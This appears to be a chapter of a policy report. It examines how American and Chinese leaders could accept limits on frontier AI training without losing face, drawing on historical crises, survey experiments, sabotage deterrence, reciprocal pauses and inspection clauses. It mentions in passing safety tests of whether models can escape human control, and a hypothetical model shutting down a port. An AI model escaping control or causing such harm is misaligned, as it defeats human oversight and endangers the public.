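Britain has brought the United States and China together before. Both were among the 28 countries that endorsed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. But Britain is a close American ally, and Beijing might suspect that Washington had approved the draft first. Trump, who opposes "globalist regulation", could in turn find a compact among 20 governments harder to accept than a bilateral deal with Xi.

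Johnson and Tullar's result also suggests that if both governments expect a British draft in 2027, they may hold back concessions in their own talks until then. Britain could reduce that risk by basing its draft on technical advice rather than on a midpoint between the two positions, so that neither government would lose anything by conceding early.

### Court rulings as cover

Argentina refused to make a concession to Chile when judges ordered it, but later accepted much the same one when the pope proposed it. The two countries disputed three small islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. In 1977 five international judges, acting as arbitrators, awarded all three to Chile. Argentina's military government declared the ruling void and prepared to invade in December 1978. Pope John Paul II then offered to mediate, and both governments, which ruled mostly Catholic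 countries, agreed.

Argentina and Chile signed a treaty in 1984 that left the islands with Chile. About 80% of Argentine voters had supported it in a referendum a few days earlier. The pope's authority probably helped, but Argentina's military rulers had also lost the Falklands War and then power, and the treaty was more favorable to Argentina's claims at sea than the judges' award had been. The mediation took nearly six years, which is a very long time in AI development.

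Court rulings can also help leaders justify concessions. Political scientists Todd Allee and Paul Huth tested this in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), using territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995. They found that governments were more likely to seek a binding legal ruling, rather than negotiate, when their leaders faced strong opposition at home and when the public cared a lot about the territory. These leaders would have the most trouble defending a voluntary concession, so the pattern fits the idea that they go to court to let judges take the blame. But it doesn't show whether voters forgive a leader who loses in court.

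Some leaders accept court rulings against them. In 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a desert region that Chad and Libya had fought over, and Libya withdrew its troops within four months. In 2012 the same court gave Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia claimed. Colombia's president, Juan Manuel Santos, refused to comply and withdrew from the treaty that had committed his country to the court's rulings. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, notes that the opposition and the public applauded him, so defying the court was more popular than using its ruling as cover for giving way.

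The two leading AI powers have each rejected an international ruling against them, as Colombia did, rather than accepting it, as Libya did. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment against it over its support for rebels in Nicaragua and the mining of the country's harbours. China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea, and called the 2016 ruling null and void. Neither government is likely to let foreign judges decide how much AI it may develop.

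Governments might accept a panel with a much smaller job, such as deciding whether a particular training run had exceeded an agreed ceiling. A government that then stopped the run could say it was correcting a technical error. Such a panel could help only once the ceiling existed, so it wouldn't get governments to agree to a ceiling.

### New information as a reason to change course

Voters seem to accept new information as a reason for dropping a threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), recruited 2,226 Americans online and gave them a version of Tomz's invasion story. When the president said the United States would stay out, and it did, 51% approved. When the president threatened to send troops and then didn't, 29% approved. In another version, the president dropped the threat after receiving new information that intervening wasn't in the national interest,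 and military experts agreed. In that case, 65% approved.

The idea came from Levendusky and Horowitz's *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), which had found a smaller difference in the same direction. Approval was 39% for a president who dropped a threat after citing new information and 33% for one who never got involved. The gap wasn't statistically significant. The safer conclusion from the two studies is that a good reason can roughly cancel the penalty for backing down, but may not leave a leader better off than one who never made the threat.

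The later study's comparison also has a problem. The new-information group read that experts opposed intervention, but respondents who read that the president had stayed out from the start did not. The new-information group therefore had more reason to think the president had made the right choice, and some of the 65% may have been approving of the policy itself rather than forgiving the change of mind. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues separated the new intelligence from the experts' agreement and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence by slightly more.

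They also tested the reverse case, in which a president promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. Approval was 41%, compared with 53% for a president who had threatened to fight and did. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which repeated the experiment in 2021, again found a penalty for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out. So voters may be more tolerant of a leader who does more than promised than of one who does less. If this applies to AI, an American president would do better to present a training limit as the government taking charge of powerful companies than as the country dropping out of a race.

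### Scientific panels and incident reports

Scientists gave two rival governments this kind of cover in 1958. The Soviet Union was calling for an end to nuclear tests, and American officials objected that nobody could detect cheating. That summer, experts from both alliances met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. He could cite the experts' conclusions, rather than the Soviet demand, as his reason.

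American underground explosions in autumn 1958 indicated that the network would find it harder to tell small tests from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When American negotiators presented the data in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected that they were a pretext and refused to reopen the experts' conclusions. Governments that use scientific findings as cover for concessions therefore need to agree early who will update those findings. The talks eventually led to a treaty in 1963, but it did not ban underground tests.

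For AI, it is hard to find scientists whom both American and Chinese audiences trust. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. Beijing could easily cite that panel to justify a concession, but an American president who had opposed its creation could not. Two national bodies might work better. If American and Chinese government scientists ran the same tests on their own countries' models and found the same danger, each leader could cite his own experts.

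An accident could give governments a face-saving reason to concede more quickly than a panel could, because nobody has to arrange it. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos in April 2026 worked a little like this, since it came from an American company rather than from Beijing, and official talks revived only a few weeks later. The talks didn't require anyone to give anything up, though, so the episode is weak evidence about whether governments would accept limits.

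The response to a serious AI incident would depend largely on who investigated it. If an American model shut down a Chinese port, a purely Chinese investigation would probably blame American recklessness, and Washington would defend the company that built the model. A joint finding that all models above a certain capability were unsafe, whoever built them, would give both governments a reason to stop. The two governments would find it much easier to agree on investigators before an incident than after one.

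### Which reasons Chinese and Japanese respondents accept

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader backs down. Four justifications each raised approval compared with backing down without one: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, citing the economic costs of conflict, and accepting mediation by the United Nations. Backing down in the face of American military threats reduced approval, especially among nationalists and hawks, as the Rising Powers Initiative notes in its summary.

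The same retreat was more popular when the leader attributed it to the United Nations or to China's own interests than when the leader attributed it to the United States. A public American threat over AI could therefore undermine any other reason Xi gave for accepting a limit. This matters only to the extent that Chinese leaders worry about public opinion.

Chinese public opinion may also be less warlike than it looks from abroad. A poll reported by the University of Western Australia found little public support for fighting Japan over disputed islands. Andrew Chubb, who wrote about the results, argues that nationalistic voices online and in news comment sections make the moderate views of ordinary people hard to hear.

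A leader who has threatened military action can reduce the penalty for not carrying out the threat by taking a milder step, such as imposing sanctions, instead of doing nothing. Lin-Greenberg (2019) calls this "backing up" in *Backing up, not backing down*. In an AI dispute, a president who had threatened to cut China off from all advanced chips unless it stopped a training run could settle for inspections of the data centre. The president would still have something to show for the threat, and China might find inspections easier to accept than a shutdown.

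Nguyen Cao, in *To war or not to war* (2025), put a harsher case to 1,905 Japanese voters. China had seized one of the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and the Japanese government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. Approval depended on the reason it gave:

| Reason for backing down | Approval |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Would take China to an international court | 42% |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | 38% |
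| China was threatening war | 36% |
| Would ask the United Nations to mediate | 35% |
| China was threatening economic sanctions | 22% |

Even the best reason left most respondents unconvinced. In an earlier Japanese experiment by Shoko Kohama, Kai Quek and Atsushi Tago, in which Japan didn't lose any territory, UN mediation raised approval from about 45% to 60%, a similar improvement but enough to turn a minority into a majority. A face-saving reason may therefore matter most when the public is already close to accepting a concession. An AI agreement might be such a case, since most Americans in the polls already support some limits on AI.

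The court's first place in the table is weak evidence that a ruling would help a leader give way. The government had only promised to sue, which was a way of fighting back, and Nguyen Cao thinks respondents believed Japan would win. They might react very differently to a leader who had to give up an island because a court had ruled against Japan.

### Rules that apply to everyone

A general rule lets each leader say that their country accepted what everyone else accepted. In a survey of 2,506 mainland Chinese adults from late October 2025 to early January 2026, equal treatment was a key concern in the trade conflict with the United States. The survey's authors wrote that the public was "ready to deal but not back down", according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026). The survey didn't cover AI, but Beijing's demand that any rules work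 equally well against American companies fits this attitude.

Older arms-control treaties suggest that formal equality can matter more than equal sacrifice. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934, after failing to get equal limits, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set the same limit of zero for the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but Mikhail Gorbachev could still describe the treaty as an equal bargain.

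Japan left the naval treaty partly because it wanted an empire in Asia, and Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending, so neither decision was only about face. But the treaty's ratio gave Japanese critics a number to complain about every year, which the same limit for every country wouldn't have done.

An AI rule could avoid naming any country by, for example, requiring every developer in the world to pass the same safety test before training a model above 10²⁴ operations. The American and Chinese governments could then each say that the rule stopped the other country's companies.

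Such a rule would still let the country with the better models keep using them, and a Chinese critic would notice this. A rule that also retired every existing model above the ceiling would be more equal, but Americans would have to give up more, so Washington would be much less likely to agree.

### Restraint as domestic policy

Governments can avoid appearing to give way at all by restricting their own companies for their own reasons. Sheehan calls his version of this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer, whatever the other did, because it thought its national security required it. The two governments would exchange some testing methods and information about new threats, and would treat binding agreements as a bonus.

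Exchanging methods is risky because learning to test for a dangerous ability can teach people how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share methods that improve safety far more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary.

The talks would also help each side judge how well the other understood a danger. Chinese officials might say they were testing whether a model could escape human control. The Americans couldn't simply believe them, but after a few hours of detailed questions they would have a good idea whether anyone on the Chinese side had thought seriously about the danger. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, each government will assume the other is neglecting safety to win.

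China already requires companies to register and test their models. The United States has been much looser, but on 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's state visit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

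Trump would probably have resisted the same measures if Xi had asked for them in public. He lost little face by agreeing to the accord because it was a deal with American companies. Chinese officials can cite the accord as evidence that American companies face some restraint, which they couldn't do with the secret licensing system. They can also correctly object that the accord is voluntary. Neither the accord nor the Chinese rules cap training.

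### What holds a domestic measure in place?

A government can abandon a purely domestic measure without breaking a promise to anyone abroad. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required American companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The United States had made China no promise about this requirement, so China had no grounds for complaint.

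The nuclear powers had a similar experience after the Geneva experts' meeting. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped testing by separate announcement while they negotiated a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and exploded a bomb the next day. Two months later it tested the most powerful bomb in history. Ending even an informal pause brought Khrushchev widespread criticism, but the prospect of it did not deter him.

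Face-saving cover makes restraint easier to drop as well as easier to adopt. Suppose each government's payoff is 10 a year if both keep to a training ceiling, 6 if both race, 12 if it races alone and 2 if it alone holds back. If breaking a signed promise reduces the payoff by 5, a government that races alone for a year gets 7, so it keeps to the ceiling. If the ceiling is only a domestic rule and dropping it reduces the payoff by 1, the government gets 11 and is tempted to race.

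If one government drops the ceiling, its rival can respond by racing too, so the temptation to drop it depends on how long the change stays hidden. Over five years, keeping to the ceiling is worth 50, while dropping it is worth 35 if the rival notices after one year and 53 if it notices after four. Parallel restraint can therefore last without a promise if each government can quickly see what the other is doing. This calculation assumes that a year's head start isn't decisive, but some people in the AI race believe it could be.

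Some parallel measures have worked better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections. American officials later accused Russia of not completing its withdrawals, but nobody could confirm or disprove this without inspections.

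Bush and Gorbachev both had good reasons to get rid of those weapons anyway. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither man wanted its warheads scattered across new countries. Safety tests for AI may be similar, because a company that checks whether its model can escape control protects its own country even if nobody else does the same. Sheehan's approach suits measures of that kind. But a country that expects to win by racing alone has a reason to abandon a ceiling on training as soon as it thinks it can get away with doing so.

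The two governments could make a domestic ceiling harder to abandon by passing it as a law rather than issuing it as an order. An American president can revoke an order in a day, but needs Congress to repeal a law. Xi would face no comparable obstacle at home, so a Chinese law would reassure Washington less than an American one would reassure Beijing. To make up for the difference, Washington would probably want Beijing to sign a commitment as well, and Xi would then have to explain why China had made a promise to the United States about Chinese technology.

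## Offering a way out to a state under threat

A government that chooses to restrict its own AI companies can decide when to act and how to justify it, but one that receives an ultimatum has much less freedom. Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory is training a model that might soon do most AI research by itself, and Washington tells Beijing to stop the training run or expect an attack on the data centre. Beijing has good reason to stop only if it believes that Washington will probably attack if the run continues but probably won't if it stops, and that Chinese leaders can explain the halt to the people who could remove them.

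Suppose Beijing would lose 20 points from an attack, 6 from abandoning the run and 3 from looking beaten. Beijing puts the chance of an attack at 80% if it refuses and 10% if it complies. It would then lose an average of 16 points by refusing and 11 by complying, so it complies.

Now Washington moves more forces into the region to show that it is serious. Beijing raises its estimate of the chance of an attack after refusal to 95%. But it also starts to suspect that Washington wants to strike whatever Beijing does, and puts the chance of an attack after compliance at 55%. Beijing's expected loss is now 19 if it refuses and 20 if it complies, so the run continues, even though the threat has become more believable.

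In general, a state gives way if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *V* + *F*

where *p* is the chance of punishment after refusal, *q* is the chance of punishment after compliance, *H* is the harm the punishment would do, *V* is the value of what the state gives up and *F* is its face cost. A face-saving arrangement reduces *F*, which helps only if *p* is well above *q*. A state that expects the same punishment either way has no reason to comply, however graceful the exit.

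Giving way can also invite another demand. Suppose Washington might next ask for access to the laboratory, which would leave Beijing 8 points worse off. In the first version of the example, complying was 5 points better than refusing, so Beijing would refuse if it thought a second demand was more than about 63% likely. Fear of further demands is especially reasonable in AI, because a country that stops training while its rival continues will be weaker when the next demand comes.

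### Why strong states struggle to reassure

Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* that a threat gives the other side a choice only if it includes a promise. "One more step and I shoot" has to mean that the gunman won't shoot if the other person stops. He thought such promises were harder to make believable when the demand was to move back rather than to stay put, since someone who retreats a mile has to worry about being told to retreat another.

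Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents took the role of a policy adviser in a story set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. China promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed, and threatened provocations against American forces in the East China Sea if it refused.

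Versions of the story differed on whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and on whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable on a five-point scale, but it made China's promise of restraint about 0.2 points less believable. Having kept the agreement with Vietnam made the promise about 0.3 points more believable and had no measurable effect on how believable the threat was. On balance, both superiority and a record of stopping when China got what it asked for made respondents less willing to resist, and the record had a slightly larger effect.

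The effects are small, and a public survey about islands is only indirect evidence of how a government would react to a demand about AI. But the survey is useful because it put Americans on the receiving end, and their suspicion of a stronger China resembles what Chinese officials might feel about the United States. Those officials would also have seen Washington tighten its chip controls in 2022, 2023, 2024 and November 2026. None of these steps broke a promise to stop, but they wouldn't encourage Beijing to think that the next demand will be the last.

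The political scientist Reid Pauly thinks coercion has a built-in conflict between threats and promises, which he calls the assurance dilemma. Whatever a government does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises his article on the dilemma. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes several ways a state can suffer after it complies, even if the government making the threat is sincere.

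One reason a state may doubt that complying will spare it is that several demands share the same punishment. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear programme in the 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand. American chip controls are not tied to a single demand, because Washington justifies them by China's military modernisation as well as by AI competition. Beijing could reasonably doubt that stopping a training run would get them lifted.

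Someone other than the government making the promise may also impose the punishment. A president can promise to lift sanctions that Congress then keeps, or an ally can attack on its own. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran two days before American and Iranian officials were due to meet for nuclear talks. A government that wants its promise believed has to show that it controls such spoilers or keep them out of the negotiations.

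Finally, the concession may reveal something that provokes the other side. A laboratory that admits to one dangerous run may have to explain three earlier ones. Pauly suggests that the government making the demand should reveal what it already knows, so the target can see that a confession won't make things worse.

Iraq shows what happens when a threatened state stops believing any promise. It destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but didn't fully disclose them, and sanctions continued for years. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he stopped cooperating. In March 2003 President George W. Bush publicly gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but had said in private that American troops would go in even if he left.

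Pauly's theory doesn't fit every case. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, just after American troops conquered Iraq, even though nobody had reassured it. Pauly accepts that fear alone caused this. But Iran secretly continued part of the work. Such partial compliance would be particularly unhelpful in AI, where the purpose of the demand is to know that a dangerous training run has stopped.

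Threats over nuclear programmes have worked fairly often. Pauly counts at least some concession in 15 of 21 attempts (71%), compared with about 35% for threats in general. He includes partial and temporary concessions, so the figure is better evidence that states will concede than that their concessions will last.

### Libya gives up its weapons

Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, had wanted a nuclear bomb since 1970. By the late 1990s his country was under both United Nations and American sanctions, and Washington and London attached different conditions to lifting each. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, while the lifting of American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999.

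In early 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons. According to Pauly, the talks made little progress for months because Qaddafi suspected a trap. He feared that if he admitted to a nuclear programme, Washington might use the admission to justify attacking him.

That October, American and British officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. John Bolton, a State Department hawk who didn't know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. The head of the CIA stopped him, and intelligence officers showed the Libyans the evidence in private. Seif al-Islam later said this discretion had reassured his father that the two governments weren't looking for an excuse to attack. Libya let a technical team in within two weeks.

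In mid-December American troops captured Saddam, and Qaddafi hesitated again. When Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned him, Qaddafi said he didn't want to look as if he had given in to Washington and feared an attack if he admitted having the weapons. Blair promised that Britain and the United States would respond positively to a clear statement.

On 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced that the country had decided "with its own free will" to give up its banned weapons. Qaddafi, who disliked the wording, left the announcement to the minister and endorsed it in one sentence. Blair praised a "courageous decision". Nobody in Washington or London publicly demanded that Qaddafi admit defeat.

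The timing fits Pauly's account better than that of Bush's vice president, Dick Cheney, who later credited the Iraq war and pointed out that Libya's announcement came five days after Saddam's capture. Before the capture, Libya had shown inspectors the most secret parts of its programme, and the capture nearly made Qaddafi withdraw. But the fear of invasion and the cost of sanctions surely gave him a reason to negotiate. He was also giving up a programme that had struggled for decades to make technical progress. A government whose AI laboratory was weeks from a breakthrough would be giving up much more.

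Libya benefited from the bargain. Washington lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Britain signed a letter that year in which each country promised not to use force against the other. In 2011, Libyans rebelled and Qaddafi's troops advanced on rebel cities. American, British and other NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

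The Western governments said they were intervening to protect civilians, a reason unrelated to the weapons. According to Pauly, President Barack Obama and his senior advisers barely considered the 2003 bargain when they decided to intervene. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons. To a foreign government, that lack of attention is as alarming as a deliberate betrayal, because it suggests that later presidents may not remember what an earlier one promised.

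North Korea's Foreign Ministry said in March 2011 that the disarmament of Libya had been a tactic to prepare for invasion. When Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its officials reacted furiously. Even after what happened to Libya, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, although its supreme leader had complained that Washington went back on its commitments. Three years later President Trump abandoned that agreement and restored the sanctions.

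### Syria hands over most of its chemical weapons

Syria's way out in 2013 also had to be acceptable to US President Barack Obama, who had made the threat. Obama had said in August 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and Obama prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. But the British Parliament voted against taking part, and Congress seemed likely to reject Obama's request for approval.

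On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether President Bashar al-Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but said Assad wasn't about to do it. Within hours Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, turned the remark into a proposal, and Syria welcomed it. Five days later the United States and Russia agreed on a timetable for removing and destroying the stockpile by mid-2014.

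Assad told Russian television that he was giving up the weapons because Russia had asked, and that American threats had played no part. Obama could say the threat of force had worked, and he no longer needed a vote in Congress. The agreement also reassured Assad. Obama had been calling for him to leave power since 2011, but the agreement dealt only with chemical weapons, and Washington needed his government to stay in place and cooperate until the inspectors had finished.

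Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The limited air strikes Obama planned could hardly have destroyed as much. But inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and within days Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base. That October, investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the Syrian government responsible for releasing the sarin. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the organisation's inspectors suspected that Syria had far more chemical weapons sites than he had declared.

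Assad gave up most of the stockpile because he believed Washington might attack if he refused. Once the crisis passed, he evidently thought he could get away with keeping and using the rest, and for several years he was right. The agreement saved face for both presidents, but because Obama had presented it as a success, he was reluctant to admit that the problem remained.

A government that compares the two cases could conclude that cheating is safer than disarming. Qaddafi surrendered his nuclear programme and was dead within eight years, while Assad cheated and ruled for another eleven. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since Assad survived mainly because Russia and Iran fought for him, and Qaddafi had also cheated, by hiding shells filled with mustard gas. But a Chinese or American official under threat might still hold something back, and a copy of an AI model is much easier to hide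 than a tonne of nerve agent.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any country close to building superintelligence would endanger all the others, because it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and everyone would suffer if it lost control. They therefore expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, through anything from covert interference to physical attack, to deter bids for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

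The idea has some face-saving advantages. A government that never starts a project doesn't have to admit that a threat deterred it. If a rival secretly disrupts a training run, the victim can blame a technical fault and avoid pressure to retaliate. Each side would also be threatening the other, and Pauly expects promises of restraint to be more believable between equals, because each can punish the other for breaking its word.

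Those advantages shrink once a training run is under way and its owner has boasted about it, because stopping then looks like surrender. An open attack would be worse, since the provocation experiments suggest it would make the attacked state's public more willing to fight.

The state making the threat also has to tell the target what to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. But they list defining the thresholds among the problems with no tidy solution. Beijing can't be sure that any amount of compliance will be enough if it can't tell which models Washington would accept as commercial and which Washington would see as a bid for dominance.

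Some critics doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They might change their minds if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, and Rendall and colleagues note that Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba. The threat would therefore be least believable early on, when the target would lose least by stopping, and would become more believable as the target neared success and had more to lose.

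Others worry about what happens if covert sabotage becomes harder. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that each country must be able to see the other's projects and interfere with them. Security at an AI laboratory would have to keep out terrorists but not a rival government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more favourable to deterrence because it would slow both countries down. But they warn that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

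Whether a state under threat has an acceptable way out also depends on what the country making the threat does with its own AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the fear that a state with powerful AI would use it to destroy another country's independence, and argues that a rival might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent that. If Washington stops a Chinese training run but continues an American one, a promise not to bomb the Chinese data centre doesn't address Beijing's larger worry that the United States will use its AI to end China's independence.

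Barnett and Scher think mutual threats of sabotage carry a high risk of war. They would prefer that countries use the period of slower development to reach an agreement, and they ask whether believable promises of non-aggression, or a share in the benefits of AI, could help countries move from threats to an agreement.

### A way out of a training run

Suppose Washington still wants the Chinese run from the first example to stop. It could offer a reciprocal pause, in which an American company stops a comparable run for the same 60 days. This would do a lot to persuade Beijing that complying is safe, because the demand would no longer look like a trick to get ahead. Xi could also tell his colleagues that the Americans had stopped too. The threat would remain, although Beijing might wonder whether a president willing to pause an American run would really fight.

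*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents a model in which two countries can both prefer a joint pause to a race but still keep racing, because each fears that the other will carry on alone. The temptation to cut corners and speed up is strongest when they are nearly level. A pause of the same length may also demand more of one side than the other. A company that stops with 90% of its training run complete gives up a model it could almost use, while a company that stops at 10% loses little. Trump would also have to explain why he had paused an American project because of something China did.

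Beijing could instead announce a safety review of its own, and say that Chinese regulators had ordered the laboratory to stop while they tested the model. This would be the easiest version to explain at home, as Libya's claim to have acted of its "own free will" was. It would also hide from other governments that pressure on China works. But Washington would know, so the review wouldn't make a second American demand less likely. The review also wouldn't prove that the run had stopped, and if Washington doubted the announcement, it might attack a government that was complying.

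A joint check would deal with that danger. A few American and Chinese specialists could confirm that the run had stopped, which would make it harder for Washington to justify an attack. Beijing would be wary of letting the Americans in, because they might discover other projects or learn how to disrupt the data centre later. It would be more likely to agree if the visitors had only one question to answer and if Washington had already shown what it knew, as it did with Libya. The check would be the hardest part for Beijing to defend at home, unless Chinese specialists visited an American site at the same time.

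The three arrangements cover each other's weaknesses, so Washington would do best to combine them. It could deliver the warning and its evidence privately, name one training run and one punishment, and raise its complaints about chips and open-source models later. Both countries would pause, Beijing would announce its safety review, and the specialists would visit. The president would welcome China's decision without mentioning a threat. He would need to make sure beforehand that no ally or department planned to act on its own.

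Beijing would be taking a smaller risk than Qaddafi did. Libya shipped its equipment abroad and couldn't get it back, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a laboratory can resume a paused run roughly where it left off. If Washington broke its word by adding a new demand, Beijing could resume training. That makes the offer easier to accept but much less useful to Washington, because on day 61 the Chinese laboratory could continue the same run, perhaps at a site that American intelligence hasn't found.

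## Phases, exit clauses and inspections

If a laboratory can resume a paused training run after 60 days, the two governments need to agree on what happens next. A longer agreement also has to keep political support, because a president who signs it once may have to admit a rival's inspectors every month and defend the limits again at each renewal. The clauses on timing, exit and inspection determine how often a leader has to be seen giving way and how much the other side could get away with.

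### Matching steps and equal numbers

When both sides act on the same day, neither has to give in first. But matching steps may not be equally easy to undo. If an American company deletes a half-trained model while a Chinese company only pauses training one, both governments can announce a sacrifice, but only the Chinese company can resume training from where it stopped.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages leading to their training limits, so that neither government has to accept everything at once. The presidents would start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Officials would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after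 taking these steps. In the later stages, the two countries would bring the agreement into force, use the time to make superintelligence safe, and finally allow it.

Governments lose almost no face in the early stages because nobody gives up a model. But these stages have no dates and no penalty for stopping, so a government could collect its rival's disclosures for years and never accept a limit.

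Equal limits let both leaders quote the same number at home, even when it affects them differently. The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations applies only to new models, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Companies could train those older models further, using up to 10²³ more operations, so the leading country would keep its head start and could extend it within that limit.

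The same limit on inspections can also subject one country to closer scrutiny than another. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, in each country per year. If China had 200 sites worth checking and the United States had 800, inspectors could visit 10% of the Chinese sites each year but only 2.5% of the American ones.

### Freezes described as temporary

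A government can pause an activity without admitting that it had no right to pursue it. Iran did this with uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken much further, material for bombs. It told Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 that it would suspend enrichment, and the four countries' agreement of November 2004 called the suspension voluntary and "not a legal obligation".

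The negotiators argued for months over whether the suspension covered making centrifuge parts. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator at the time, later said Iran had used the calm to finish installing equipment at a plant in Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. Iran restarted work there in August 2005.

A temporary halt to AI training would have a similar loophole unless it covered preparation. A laboratory could spend the pause building data centres, collecting data and improving its algorithms. It would then emerge with a faster programme without breaking any promise.

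### When the limits should end

Researchers have written much more about what an AI agreement should restrict than about how it should end, which Finke (2026) addresses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Governments might end an agreement because it has achieved its purpose, or one of them might want to leave before then. Good clauses reduce the chance of early withdrawal and make it more likely that the agreement ends because it has succeeded.

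Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap computing power and to raise the cap in steps as conditions are met. No government could switch off another's chips remotely, so each would comply mainly to protect its reputation. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies an achievement that would end it; they mostly deal with what happens when a country wants to leave.

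Finke rates possible conditions for lifting the limits on four qualities:

| Condition for lifting the limits | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
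| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to defend at home. A leader can tell critics that the limit ends in 2031, and nobody has to decide whether the rival has behaved well enough. But the limit would end on that date whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected it to lapse would prepare to start training much larger models the day after, and would lobby against renewal.

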